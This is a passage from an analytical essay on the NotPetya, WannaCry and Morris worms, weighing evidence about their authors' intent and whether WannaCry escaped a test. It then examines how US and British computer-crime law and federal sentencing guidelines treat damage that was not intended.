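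Talos went further in July 2017. After confirming that the worm had entered through M.E.Doc, it concluded that the targets were Ukraine and the organisations that chose to do business with it. Steinberg and colleagues think Russia wanted to punish foreign companies in Ukraine and send a message to any country trying to distance itself from Moscow. The message would have been effective, since a company that paid its taxes in Ukraine could lose its whole global network. But Talos inferred the targets mainly from the delivery route, which would have produced the same victims even if the attackers had cared only about Ukrainian companies. Steinberg and colleagues cite American intelligence for the aim of retaliating against businesses in Ukraine, but they reproduce none of the evidence.

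Talos also pointed out that by using M.E.Doc so openly, the attackers gave up their secret access to most of Ukraine's businesses in one day. They presumably wanted a large effect in return, though it could have been large within Ukraine alone.

Both security companies have changed their wording. In an undated press release about its research, ESET mentioned "collateral damage" and credited the attackers with "a deep understanding of the resources at their disposal". Collateral damage is harm to someone other than the target, and an attacker may well foresee it, so the phrase fits poorly with the idea that the worm's authors did not understand it. Talos moved the other way. In 2017 it counted organisations connected to Ukraine among the targets, but after a new attack on the country in January 2022, CyberScoop reported Talos's advice that such organisations should protect themselves from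 "potential collateral damage".

An American court has considered a related question without settling this one. Merck's insurers refused to pay about $699 million, citing a policy exclusion for "hostile/warlike action", but a New Jersey appeals court rejected their argument in May 2023. *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack* (Sams, 2023) reports that the judges described an attack on a "noncombatant firm" and its customers, outside any armed conflict. They held that the exclusion did not cover such an attack even if a government was behind it, so they did not need to decide whether anyone had wanted to hurt Merck.

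### Wanting the damage and accepting the risk

The answer depends on which foreign damage is meant. The attackers infected M.E.Doc's customers indiscriminately, including the Ukrainian offices of foreign companies. They had spent more than two months inside the supplier's systems, so they must have known who its customers were. They at least foresaw the damage to those offices, and Talos may be right that they wanted it.

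The evidence of intent is weaker for the damage in Copenhagen or New Jersey. The attackers did not add WannaCry's internet-wide search, which could have reached more foreign victims. There is also no sign that they tried to keep the worm in Ukraine by excluding companies' foreign branches or having the worm check its location. Their choices fit best with people who aimed at Ukraine, knew that the worm could spread through companies' connections to other countries, and released it anyway. In criminal law, that is closer to recklessness than to an intention to harm the foreign firms.

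A narrower form of ESET's original view is still possible. The attackers may have accepted that some foreign companies would suffer and still have been surprised by how much. Without their messages or testimony, nobody can say whether they expected malware delivered through a tax program in Odessa to stop 17 port terminals.

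## Was WannaCry released before it was ready?

On 12 May 2017, six weeks before NotPetya, the WannaCry worm began encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding $300 in bitcoin to restore them. It reached hundreds of thousands of machines in more than 150 countries. In England it infected at least 37 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services. Other trusts disconnected their computers as a precaution, and the health service cancelled 6,912 appointments in a week.

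WannaCry searched the whole internet for victims, so its authors can hardly have meant to confine it to one country, as NotPetya's authors may have. Some analysts think, however, that the worm escaped from a test before its authors had finished it.

The fullest account of how WannaCry was made is *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), in which an FBI agent set out the evidence for charging Park Jin Hyok, a programmer at what Shields called a North Korean front company, over WannaCry and several other attacks. The complaint gives the prosecution's side and only had to show probable cause. It draws partly on research by Symantec, which had already linked WannaCry to the Lazarus Group, the hackers behind the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

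### Two versions that needed a break-in

The May worm was the third version of WannaCry. Symantec first saw the ransomware on 10 February 2017, when it infected more than 100 computers at a single organisation within two minutes. The attackers had already broken in and stolen passwords. They gave a separate tool a list of addresses, and it logged in to those computers and copied the ransomware across.

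A second version appeared on 27 March and hit at least five organisations, with no obvious pattern in their industries or locations. In one attack that Symantec reconstructed, the attackers stole passwords, left the network alone for three days, scanned it, and waited two more days before placing the ransomware on it. They had given the file an extension that would stop Windows from running it, and changed the extension just before they needed the file. Symantec thought this was probably meant to avoid starting the program too early. About 45 minutes later, the attackers began copying their tools to other machines.

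Neither earlier version was a worm, because someone had to steal the passwords and choose the addresses. The May version kept the ransomware almost unchanged but spread using EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked the exploit in April, and it reportedly came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). With EternalBlue, the program could enter any reachable computer that lacked Microsoft's March update, without a password or anyone directing it.

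### Three days in May

After the leak, a security analyst at the company RiskSense took the exploit apart and posted his research on 18 and 21 April. On 9 May RiskSense published working code so that testers could check their clients' systems for the flaw. The security company BAE Systems concluded that at least part of this code had probably gone into WannaCry, which was spreading on 12 May. Shields had records of visits to the analyst's blog from a North Korean address that the suspects used, on 23 and 26 April and on 10, 11 and 12 May.

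If BAE Systems was right, the authors had three days at most to fit the code into their program and test the result. But they didn't have to write the whole worm in that time. The encryption had been in use since February, and the blog visits suggest that the group had been following work on the exploit for more than two weeks before RiskSense published its code. They could have built much of the rest in those weeks. Shields doesn't give a time of day for the last visit, which was on the day of the outbreak. It might have been by a programmer who was still fixing something or by someone who wanted to see what the researchers were saying.

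The short time spent editing the May worm's ransom note is weak evidence of haste. According to file metadata cited in the affidavit, someone spent 156 minutes editing the note for the second version and only four minutes on the note for the May worm. Shields used these figures to argue that the authors had made the later note from the earlier one. The two notes differed only slightly, so four minutes would have been enough even if the authors had months to spare.

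### Three explanations

Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, is the best-known advocate of the theory that WannaCry escaped by accident. In Threatpost's *Someone Failed to Contain WannaCry*, he called the worm "version 0.0 and never intended to be in the wild", and said he was 100 percent sure. On this view, a copy spread from an unpatched test machine to the public internet. Three days after the outbreak, Wetzel (2017) suggested a different kind of accident in *What Is WannaCry?*, an analysis for the security company Recorded Future. He thought the criminals had meant to attack selected targets and that the attacks had gone "horribly wrong".

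The authors may also have released the worm on purpose, either in a hurry with little testing or as planned once it did what they wanted. An escape, a hasty release and a planned release should each have left different traces.

| | Escape from a test | Hasty release | Planned release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program | Missing parts and untested faults | All the main parts, with faults that more testing would have caught | Few faults, or faults that serve a purpose |
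| The first infections | Close to the developers' own machines | At a time and place the attackers chose | At a time and place the attackers chose |
| The authors afterwards | Surprised, and perhaps trying to stop it | Repairing faults while the worm spreads | Ready to deal with victims from the start |

An escaped test copy and a rushed release would contain many of the same mistakes, so a flaw in the code is evidence of an escape only if it would be less likely in a rushed release.

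### Why paying did not work

Ransomware usually gives each victim a separate bitcoin address so the criminals can tell who has paid. WannaCry sent all its victims to the same three addresses. Williams called this "amateur hour" and took it as a sign that the program was unfinished.

McAfee's *Is WannaCry Really Ransomware?* found that much of the payment system worked. Each infected machine generated a random identification number. When a victim pressed the "Check Payment" button, the program sent the attackers this number, the victim's locked decryption key, the bitcoin address for payment and the amount due. If the attackers' servers returned the right key, the program could restore the files. But McAfee's researchers found nothing that connected a payment to an identification number, and thought it odd that such a competent group had left out something so essential.

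According to Symantec's *What you need to know about the WannaCry Ransomware* (2017), the program contained code to create a separate payment address for each victim, but the code failed because of a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The program then fell back on three built-in addresses. This fits what McAfee saw. If every victim had had a separate address, the attackers could have used the message sent by the "Check Payment" button to work out whose payment to look for.

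A race condition can stay hidden on a developer's computer and appear only on machines that run faster or slower. The bug suggests that the authors tested too little, but that might have happened whether the worm escaped or was released in a rush. It also weakens Williams's argument, since the authors had written the part that seemed to be missing.

According to Symantec, the earlier attacks had also used only a few bitcoin addresses. With a handful of victims, the attackers could have matched payments by hand, and they tried to do so again after the May outbreak. The program began displaying instructions for victims to send their own bitcoin address through its "Contact Us" link, and Shields reports that the few who recovered their files had first contacted the attackers with proof of payment. About 330 victims paid, although the worm had infected at least 200,000 computers.

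The attackers also released a version with the fault corrected, which spread less successfully. SecurityWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Creators Make Rookie Mistake* reports that they did this soon after releasing the original, and that Symantec took it as proof that their main goal was to make money. The corrected version suggests that they wanted the worm to earn money once it was out, but they could have wanted that even if the first copy had escaped.

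### The address that stopped the worm

Each copy of WannaCry first tried to connect to a website with a long, meaningless name. If the site answered, the copy quit. Otherwise it spread and encrypted files. Nobody had registered the name when the outbreak began, so no site answered.

Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher behind the MalwareTech blog, found the domain name in the code on 12 May and registered it. Kaspersky's *The chronicle of WannaCry* says he expected infected computers to use the site to contact the attackers. Instead, new copies of the worm got a response from it and quit. MalwareTech (2017) described this the next day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*.

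The registration did not stop the worm everywhere. Copies made the check only when they started, so those already running could keep spreading to other machines. Wetzel also notes that the check did not work through a proxy, a relay that many companies put between their computers and the internet. The registration could not protect computers behind a proxy. Days later, SecurityWeek reported a live count of more than 300,000 blocked infections in 24 hours, many of them repeated attempts on the same machines.

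Williams could see why an author would want a kill switch in the worm, but he thought nobody would knowingly release one that a stranger could operate. He expected the worm to require cryptographic proof that the stop signal came from its authors, a precaution that North Korean programmers had taken in other malware. He took the weak switch as another sign that the worm was an early draft.

His argument assumes that the authors meant the check as an off switch. Hutchins came to think they did not, and Dark Reading's *WannaCry's 'Kill Switch' May Have Been a Sandbox-Evasion Tool* quotes him calling it "a badly thought out anti-analysis" tool. Security companies run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated system that imitates a normal computer. Some sandboxes answer every request for a website so that the program will reveal what it does. A program can test for such a sandbox by requesting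 a site that doesn't exist. If it gets an answer, it can quit before anyone learns much. SecureWorks' *WCry Ransomware Analysis* and Kaspersky suggest the same purpose.

If that was the purpose, the authors had no reason to demand cryptographic proof. Their mistake was to use the same domain name in every copy, so once Hutchins had registered it, the worm treated every computer that could reach the site as a sandbox. They could have avoided this by having each copy generate a new name.

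McAfee found almost no other protection against analysis in the program, and took this as a sign that the authors might have been testing its components. The lack of other protection does make a sandbox check look out of place. But a check for automated systems takes only a few lines of code, far less work than protection against a human analyst, so authors in a hurry might well have added only the check.

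After Hutchins was arrested in August 2017 over unrelated malware, rumours also circulated that he had put the check there himself to look like a hero. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) rejected them.

Whatever the check was for, WannaCry's authors knew from the start that they could stop the worm by registering the domain name, which was for sale to anyone. Symantec saw attacks surge from about 8.00 GMT, hours before Hutchins registered the name. Authors horrified by an escape could have registered it first, though they may have feared that this would expose them, or they may not have been watching. Morris arranged a warning once he saw what his worm was doing, but nobody has reported any attempt by WannaCry's authors to slow theirs.

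Versions without the check soon appeared. SecurityWeek reports that one was supposedly the work of the original criminals because it kept their bitcoin addresses. This is poor evidence that they tried to restart the worm, since a stranger who removed only the check would also have left the addresses unchanged. Whoever made this version also apparently edited the finished program byte by byte, which the original criminals had no need to do because they had the source code.

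### Searching the whole internet

The code that chose WannaCry's victims is the strongest evidence against Wetzel's theory of targeted attacks gone wrong. One function tried every address on the infected machine's local network. Another tried random addresses elsewhere on the internet and, when one responded, tried those near it, which might belong to the same organisation. Shields also describes a timer that gradually changed the range of addresses, so that the worm kept searching new ones. SecureWorks likewise found that separate parts of the program searched the local network and random addresses outside it.

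An attacker who has selected targets has no use for random addresses. The group already had a tool that accepted a list of targets, which it had used in February and in the spring, and it replaced that tool with one that could not be directed at chosen targets. Wetzel also noted that nobody had touched the ransom money, then almost $26,000, and thought this showed that the criminals were frightened by the attention. But his analysis appeared only three days after the outbreak, and the group had been no quicker to move its earlier ransoms. Those attacks began in March, and it left the money alone until 20 July. On 3 August it moved the money from the May worm, more than $140,000, and converted it into Monero, a cryptocurrency.

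WannaCry could still have escaped from a test, since its random search would have spread it if its authors ran it on a machine connected to the internet. But the search shows that they meant the worm to reach strangers' computers at some point, and they set no limit on how many.

### Where it started

The location of the first infection might settle whether the release was premature, but nobody has established it. Neither Symantec nor SecureWorks could say how the worm first got into an organisation. Wetzel passed on an FBI alert blaming deceptive emails or compromised remote-login connections, which would imply a deliberate release. He also placed the earliest infections in Spain. At the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017), a US official said that the first warning came from partners in the Asia-Pacific region. A worm that picks random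 addresses could have appeared in both places within minutes, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict.

The timing is just as ambiguous. Attacks surged at about 8.00 GMT, which was 4.30 on a Friday afternoon in Pyongyang. Someone could plausibly have released the worm by accident at work then, or launched it deliberately at the end of the week. SecurityWeek notes that many vulnerable computers were switched off over the weekend, so Friday was a poor choice for an attacker who wanted as many victims as possible, but it might have suited one who hoped fewer security staff would be on duty.

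### Was the damage the point?

The US government thought the attackers wanted destruction. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, told reporters in December 2017 that WannaCry was "meant to cause havoc" and that the money was a side benefit. He reasoned that anyone who wanted to earn much from ransomware would have unlocked the computers of victims who paid.

The race condition is a simpler explanation for that failure, and it is hard to see why the authors would have made a corrected version if they did not care about payment. A planner who wanted havoc would also have had no reason to include a check that let one person stop most of it by registering a website. Bossert relied partly on intelligence he could not share, but his public remarks were more about who was responsible than what they wanted. When a reporter asked how the evidence showed intent, he answered that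 the pattern of victims reflected how well they had defended their computers.

McAfee considered money, disruption and a test of WannaCry's components as possible motives, but did not choose between them. It also wondered whether the attackers had made basic errors on purpose to look like amateurs, although those errors cost them most of the ransom.

### Haste or escape

A hasty release needs the fewest assumptions. It would explain the payment fault, the careless website check and why the worm appeared so soon after RiskSense published its code. It also fits the random search and the authors' efforts to collect money afterwards. An escape would explain the same faults, but only if the authors had tested the worm on a machine with an open route to the internet and then decided to profit from the accident instead of stopping it. Neither assumption is far-fetched, and the renamed file in the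 spring attack shows that the group had thought about a program starting too soon. But the evidence does not justify Williams's certainty. A carefully planned release is the least likely of the three explanations.

The difference between a hasty release and an accidental escape may also be less clear than it looks. McAfee's suggestion that WannaCry's authors were testing components would fit a trial on strangers' computers. Such a trial would still have been a release, even if they expected a few hundred infections and got hundreds of thousands.

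Under all of these accounts, the authors deliberately built WannaCry to spread, even if it escaped before they meant to release it. They took a leaked exploit that needed no password, added code to search the whole internet, and attached ransomware that they had already used on at least six organisations.

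## What does criminal law require when the damage was not intended?

In January 1990 a federal jury convicted Robert Morris over a worm that slowed other people's computers until they crashed. He had meant the worm to break into the computers but had apparently tried to avoid damaging them. On appeal, the Second Circuit ruled in 1991 that the government had to prove only that he meant to break in, not that he meant to cause the harm.

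### A word that Congress did not repeat

Prosecutors had charged Morris with an offence that Congress added to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. It applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or prevents authorised use of the computer, causing losses of at least $1,000 within a year. "Federal interest" computers were, broadly, those that the government or banks used and those involved in an offence that crossed state lines.

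Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to everything that followed it, so the government had to prove that he meant to shut people out of their computers. The government replied that a comma separated the words about access from the words about damage. Courts had often applied an adverb at the start of a criminal statute to its later clauses, so the judges did not think the comma settled the matter and turned to the history of the wording.

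The 1984 version of the offence punished people who "knowingly" accessed a computer and then "knowingly" altered its information or prevented its use. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" and used the new word only once, next to access. A Senate committee explained that "knowingly" might cover people who entered someone else's files by accident. This concern suggested to the judges that the stricter word applied only to entering the computer.

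The government also pointed out that other offences in the statute still named a state of mind twice, so Congress evidently knew how to require intention for both parts. Morris replied that those offences used two different states of mind, one for access and another for the result, so the drafters had to name both. Where only one applied, he argued, they could name it once to cover both parts. The judges found this plausible for the other offences, but it could not explain the 1984 text, in which Congress had used the same word twice.

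Morris's best evidence came from the committee reports. The Senate report described the offence as aimed at people who intentionally alter, damage or destroy data, and the House report called it a "malicious damage" felony. The court treated these remarks as isolated. They deserve more weight, since "malicious damage" does not naturally describe a break-in that caused damage by accident. But both houses had voted for the change in wording, while only committees had written the descriptions.

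Morris also claimed that he had at most exceeded the access he was allowed. His accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley entitled him to send mail to other computers on the network and look up their users. The judges replied that he had instead used flaws in the mail and finger programs to get into computers where he had no account, and had also guessed passwords. The same reasoning would defeat this argument for most worm authors, because a worm that spreads through security flaws enters machines without their owners' permission.

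The trial judge, Howard Munson, sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, and ordered him to pay the costs of his supervision. The maximum prison term was five years.

In *United States v. Sablan* (1996), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, followed the Morris ruling. Bernadette Sablan, whom a bank in Guam had recently dismissed, entered its building at night and logged in to its main computer with her old password. The government accused her of changing and deleting files, while she said she had only opened some and logged off. Either way, the files were badly damaged. She argued that the Constitution required the government to prove a guilty state of mind about the damage too. The court disagreed because a person who deliberately enters a computer without permission is already doing something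 wrong, so the law did not punish the innocent.

That reasoning explains why Sablan could be guilty of something, but not why an accident should decide how serious her crime was. The *Model Penal Code* is more cautious and would require the prosecution to show that the result was a probable consequence of the act, even where the offence requires no state of mind about that result.

### Three offences in place of one

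By 1996 Congress had replaced Morris's offence with three others, which differ mainly in the state of mind they require about the damage. The current text, published on govinfo, applies to "protected" computers, a term defined broadly enough to include almost any machine connected to the internet. It defines damage as any impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

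| Offence in 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5) | What the person must do | State of mind about the damage | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Intentional damage | Knowingly transmit a program, code or command | Intention | 10 years |
| (B) Reckless damage | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Recklessness | 5 years |
| (C) Damage with no stated mental element | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None | 1 year |

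The five- and ten-year maximums apply only if the offence caused one of several listed harms, such as losses of $5,000 within a year or damage to ten computers. Otherwise the maximum is one year. For offence (C), the prosecution must prove loss as well as damage. People with earlier convictions can face longer terms. If someone who intentionally damages a computer also knowingly or recklessly causes a death, the maximum is life.

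In effect, Congress kept the Morris ruling on guilt but gave Morris's objection some weight in the penalty. A hacker who breaks in and causes damage by accident is still guilty, but faces a maximum of one year instead of five. To seek the higher maximum, a prosecutor must prove recklessness. The Ninth Circuit's *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model jury instruction, requires jurors to be sure that the defendant intended the unauthorised access and recklessly impaired the data or system.

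### Britain and the treaties

Under section 3 of the British Computer Misuse Act, people commit an offence if they do something to a computer that they know they have no authority to do, and either intend to impair the working of a computer or are reckless about it. The intention or recklessness need not concern any particular computer. The offence does not require any actual impairment, so someone whose worm fails on its first day is as guilty as someone whose worm stops a hospital, provided they had the same state of mind. The maximum sentence is ten years.

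Section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015, covers unauthorised acts that cause serious damage, or a significant risk of it, to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life where the act threatens lives or national security. Here too the person must intend the serious damage or be reckless about it, and English law treats people as reckless only if they were aware of the risk. Someone who breaks in and never thinks of the damage therefore commits neither offence and is guilty only of unauthorised access, which carries up to two years.

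The international agreements require less. The oldest is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001. Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* describes it as a list of crimes that each member must include in its own law. The crimes include unauthorised access, damage to data and serious hindering of a computer system, but only when committed intentionally. According to the convention's explanatory report, hindering a system is an offence only if the person meant to hinder it seriously, but each country decides exactly what intention means. The convention had 82 members on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

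The European Union's Directive 2013/40 also requires intention for attacks on data and systems, but the results can affect the penalty. Member states must set a maximum sentence of at least five years in prison for an intentional attack that causes serious damage or hits critical infrastructure.

The United Nations adopted its own convention against cybercrime in December 2024, and its offences also require intention. The convention is not yet in force. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reports that 72 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025 and that it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The United States did not sign there, according to The Record. Azerbaijan ratified it on 15 April 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Vietnam followed two days later, and its ambassador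 said in VOV World's *Vietnam deposits instrument of ratification of cybercrime convention with UN* that Vietnam was among the first three countries to ratify. From mid-May to 29 September, the Dutch Treaty Database logged 20 more signatures, including those of Canada, Germany and India, but no new ratifications.

These treaties set a minimum, and a country can go further, as Britain and the United States have done by punishing reckless damage. A country that did only what the treaties require would have no offence of recklessly causing damage, though it could still charge the author of a runaway worm with breaking into computers.

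### The three worms under these rules

Morris would be guilty today of the offence that states no mental element for the damage, for the reasons the Second Circuit gave in 1991. Whether he was also reckless, which would raise the maximum sentence from one year to five, is a closer question. He made the worm look for existing copies because he knew that several copies would slow a computer and eventually crash it. He then deliberately weakened that check and released the worm after very little testing. A jury could see that as taking a risk he knew about. His lawyers could reply that he thought he had dealt with the danger. Someone who believes, however carelessly, that a risk has gone is not consciously disregarding it, and is at most negligent.

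A prosecutor might even try to prove intentional damage. The worm hid on each machine and disguised itself as an ordinary program, as Morris certainly intended. If planting a hidden program impairs the integrity of a system, he intended damage to every machine he infected, however fast he expected the worm to spread. Courts have reason to be wary of this argument, because it would make nearly every deliberate intrusion a case of intentional damage and leave few cases for the other two offences to cover.

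NotPetya is a much easier case. Its developers built it to destroy data, so they intended the damage to each machine it wrecked, at least in Ukraine. A defence lawyer could argue that they never meant it to reach Pennsylvania or Copenhagen. American courts commonly answer this kind of argument with transferred intent, the rule that a person who shoots at one victim and hits another is treated as having intended to hit the second. The argument fails under the British act, which does not require the intention to concern any particular computer. In October 2020 federal prosecutors in Pittsburgh charged six Russian officers with offences that included damaging protected computers. The evidence best supports recklessness about foreign companies, but that would matter only if a court required a separate state of mind for each victim.

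If WannaCry's authors released it deliberately, however hastily, they too intended damage, because the purpose of ransomware is to encrypt other people's files. Their guilt does not depend on whether they expected 500 victims or 200,000.

A programmer whose worm escapes from a test network has not committed any of the three American offences, because each requires the person to do something on purpose to someone else's computer, either sending code to damage it or entering it without permission. The British offence has the same limit, because it requires an act that the person knows is unauthorised. If Jake Williams had been right that WannaCry escaped from a test, its authors might have been innocent of damaging the computers it reached that day, at least until they deliberately did something to keep it going.

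| Case | Break-ins deliberate? | Damage wanted? | Likely offence under section 1030(a)(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Yes | No | Damage with no stated mental element, perhaps reckless damage |
| NotPetya | Yes | Yes, though perhaps not abroad | Intentional damage |
| WannaCry, released on purpose | Yes | Yes | Intentional damage |
| WannaCry, escaped from a test | No | Not at that time | None for the escape itself |

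Even then, the authors would have been criminally liable for much of what they did. They had used the same ransomware in deliberate attacks since February, and they demanded and collected money from the May victims. The American complaint against Park Jin Hyok charged him with conspiracy, which requires an agreement to commit a crime and a step towards it, but no particular result. Laws against making malicious software might also apply. The law leaves a gap mainly for someone with no criminal plan, such as a researcher whose experiment gets out.

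### How American judges count the loss

Intention matters less once a defendant is convicted. Federal judges begin with guidelines from the U.S. Sentencing Commission. The guidelines have been advisory since a Supreme Court decision in 2005, but judges must still calculate the sentencing range they recommend. The guideline for theft, fraud and property destruction also covers computer damage. It gives the offence a starting level, usually six, and adds levels for features of the crime. A conviction for intentional damage adds four levels, while the money lost can add up to 30.

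The guideline defines loss as the greater of intended loss and actual loss. Intended loss is the harm that the defendant purposely sought to inflict. Actual loss is the reasonably foreseeable harm that resulted, meaning harm that the defendant knew or should have known was a potential result. For most economic crimes, a loss that nobody could have expected therefore does not count.

Under a special rule for computer crimes, still in the manual that took effect on 1 November 2025, judges must count certain losses under section 1030 "regardless of whether such pecuniary harm was reasonably foreseeable". These are any reasonable cost to any victim, including the cost of responding to the attack, assessing the damage and restoring systems, and any revenue lost because of interrupted service. The word "reasonable" limits what each victim may claim for repairs, but not the number of victims whose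 losses count against the defendant. Judges need only make a reasonable estimate of the total, for instance by multiplying the approximate number of victims by their average loss.

The table covers the author who planned to infect eight machines and infected 262,144, assuming each one costs $100 to clean. It also assumes a first offender with no other adjustments, and uses the loss thresholds in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), which will apply from 1 November 2026 unless Congress intervenes.

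| Machines counted | Loss | Levels added | Recommended prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, as the author planned | $800 | 0 | 0–6 months |
| 1,000, if a court found only these foreseeable | $100,000 | 6 | 10–16 months |
| 262,144, as actually happened | $26.2 million | 20 | 63–78 months |

Under the special rule, the judge uses the last row. The defendant's mental state then affects the sentence through the statutory maximum. The recommended sentence falls to one year if the jury convicted only on offence (C), and to five years if the damage was reckless. For intentional damage, the four extra levels raise the range to 97–121 months, which ends just above the ten-year maximum. Bringing several charges can lead to a longer total sentence, because judges may run the sentences one after another. So whether an author who caused $26 million of accidental damage faces one year or several depends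 a good deal on which charges the prosecutor brings.

The 2026 amendments leave the special rule alone and raise the loss thresholds for inflation. The top increase, 30 levels, will apply to losses above $750 million instead of $550 million. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) explains that because money has lost value, the same dollar amount now reflects less "harm and culpability". This reasoning treats the amount lost as a measure of blame as well as damage. That is fair for a fraudster, who usually knows roughly how much he is taking, but the amount measures little besides damage when someone's worm spread 30,000 times further than planned.

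The special rule for computer crimes may also be open to legal challenge. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 827* explains that in 2022 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit refused to follow part of the commentary on loss because it went beyond the text of the guideline. The Commission responded in November 2024 by moving the main definitions into the guideline, including the one that limits actual loss to foreseeable harm, but it left the rule for computer crimes in the commentary. A defendant could now argue that this rule contradicts the guideline it is supposed to explain, because it counts unforeseeable harm. The Third Circuit includes Pennsylvania, where prosecutors brought the NotPetya case.

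The Sentencing Act 2020 sets a broader rule for English judges, who must consider the offender's culpability and any harm that the offence caused, was intended to cause or might foreseeably have caused. This includes accidental harm and foreseeable harm that never occurred. No table sets how many years accidental harm adds to a sentence.

### What the prosecutors thought

Some lawyers who had prosecuted computer crime were uneasy about counting unintended loss. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Understanding New Technology Offenses* transcribes a 2000 symposium at which the moderator, Michael O'Neill, recalled throwing rocks through the windows of an abandoned factory when he was 14. He could only break glass, but a teenager who did something similar to a computer system, he said, could cause enormous damage without meaning any more harm.

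Mark Rasch, who had prosecuted Morris, extended the story. In his version, one of the rocks lands in a volatile substance that the boy knows nothing about, and the fire destroys the factory and some nearby houses. Rasch accepted that the boy might go to prison for years because the consequences were so much worse, but he doubted that the law should treat him like someone who had lit a match to burn the houses down. He thought that loss figures greatly overstated the seriousness of Morris's crime, because Morris had caused losses that may have reached $90 million or more but had intended little or none. He proposed letting judges sentence below the guidelines when the damage far exceeded what the defendant intended.

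Scott Charney, who had headed the Justice Department's computer crime section for most of the 1990s, asked how much of the Morris worm's damage a sentence should reflect. If judges applied the loss table to the sums reported after virus outbreaks, he said, everyone would get life. The statutory maximums make that an exaggeration, but he had a strong objection to the sums themselves, because most companies did not assess their damage reliably and most published figures were guesses. Rasch, for example, put the Morris worm's damage at both $90 million and $96 million, and the Cornell commission had dismissed the larger figure as grossly exaggerated. Under the 2026 table, a loss of $96 million adds 24 levels, while a tenth of that adds 18. For a first offender with no other adjustments, the sentencing range would start at about eight years for the larger loss and just over four for the smaller.

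Charney also asked whether the original author should be held responsible for altered versions that other people release. He had no solution, and the special rule does not provide one, because the loss must still result from the defendant's own offence. But he also warned that the law sends offenders a dangerous message if they learn that they will not be punished as long as nothing bad happens.

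Martha Stansell-Gamm, his successor at the Justice Department, described a teenager in Massachusetts who got into a telephone switch and typed "Y" at a prompt to restart it. This cut off telephone service and closed a local airport whose runway lights depended on the switch. She thought it was unclear whether he knew what the command would do. In her view, the legal question should be whether such consequences ought to surprise people, and the answer would change as people learned more about computers.

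The Commission did not adopt Rasch's approach. Within five years its commentary included a rule counting computer losses whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. In 2025 the Commission removed all formal departures from the guidelines, though judges can still impose a lower sentence because the guidelines are advisory.

### Luck and blame

The dispute about loss reflects an older one about luck. Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) describes a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked and runs over a child. If no child had stepped into the road, the driver would have done the same wrong but would blame himself only slightly. Nagel thought our beliefs about blame conflict, because we think people are to blame only for what they control, yet we blame them more when things beyond their control turn out badly. He did not claim to have resolved the conflict.

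The first version of Code Red was nearly harmless and the second was highly damaging, though they differed only in how they chose a starting number. If two people had each released one version, with the same aim and without checking that line of code, they would have behaved equally badly. Under the loss table, however, the person who released the first version might face a few months in prison, and the other many years.

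David Lewis (1989), in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, looked for a justification for such differences among people who try to kill and either succeed or fail. He observed that we could punish them all alike by making each draw lots for a severe or a mild sentence. The present system does something very similar, with the success or failure of the crime serving as the draw. Each offender faces the same risk of the heavier sentence, so in one sense the system treats them equally. Lewis offered this as the best explanation he could find, but was not sure that it made the practice just.

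The idea of punishing according to the damage caused fits a worm author who knows the odds. Someone who releases a program with a one in a hundred chance of crippling a country accepts the same chance of a long sentence, and a more dangerous worm carries a greater risk of one. The idea fits Morris badly, because he did not know he was risking a crash. The damage also depends on decisions the author has no part in, such as whether a shipping company has divided its network.

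There are better arguments for counting results than Lewis's. The victims' losses are real, and a court that ignored them in sentencing would be treating a ruined business as irrelevant. A large loss is also some evidence of how dangerous the act was, which matters because only the worm's author knows what he expected. And people who break into computers have already chosen to expose others to some risk. English law reasons this way about unlawful act manslaughter, where an attacker can be guilty of a death that he never foresaw. But unlike the American sentencing rule, it requires that any sober and reasonable person would recognise that the attack carried a risk of some harm.

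Such a limit seems right for worms too, and few worm authors would get off lightly under it. Before 1988 a careful student might not have realised how quickly a worm could cross the internet. After the Morris worm, Slammer and WannaCry, anyone capable of writing a worm ought to know that it may reach every vulnerable machine it can contact. Judges could therefore count nearly all the damage as foreseeable without the special rule. Dropping that rule would mainly help people like the boy at the telephone switch, whose single keystroke closed an airport.

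The law has little trouble convicting someone who releases a worm on purpose. An author who planned to infect eight machines would be guilty even if the worm had stopped at eight, provided it had caused some damage and loss. Infecting more machines adds years in prison, and the author learns how many were infected only after releasing the worm.

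## What can punishment deter when nobody chose the harm?

Whether a heavy sentence for a worm's damage deters its author depends on how much damage the author expects before releasing it. An author who expects little has little reason to fear the sentence.

### An author's calculation

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. Punishment is one of the costs, and it deters them less if they are likely to escape it.

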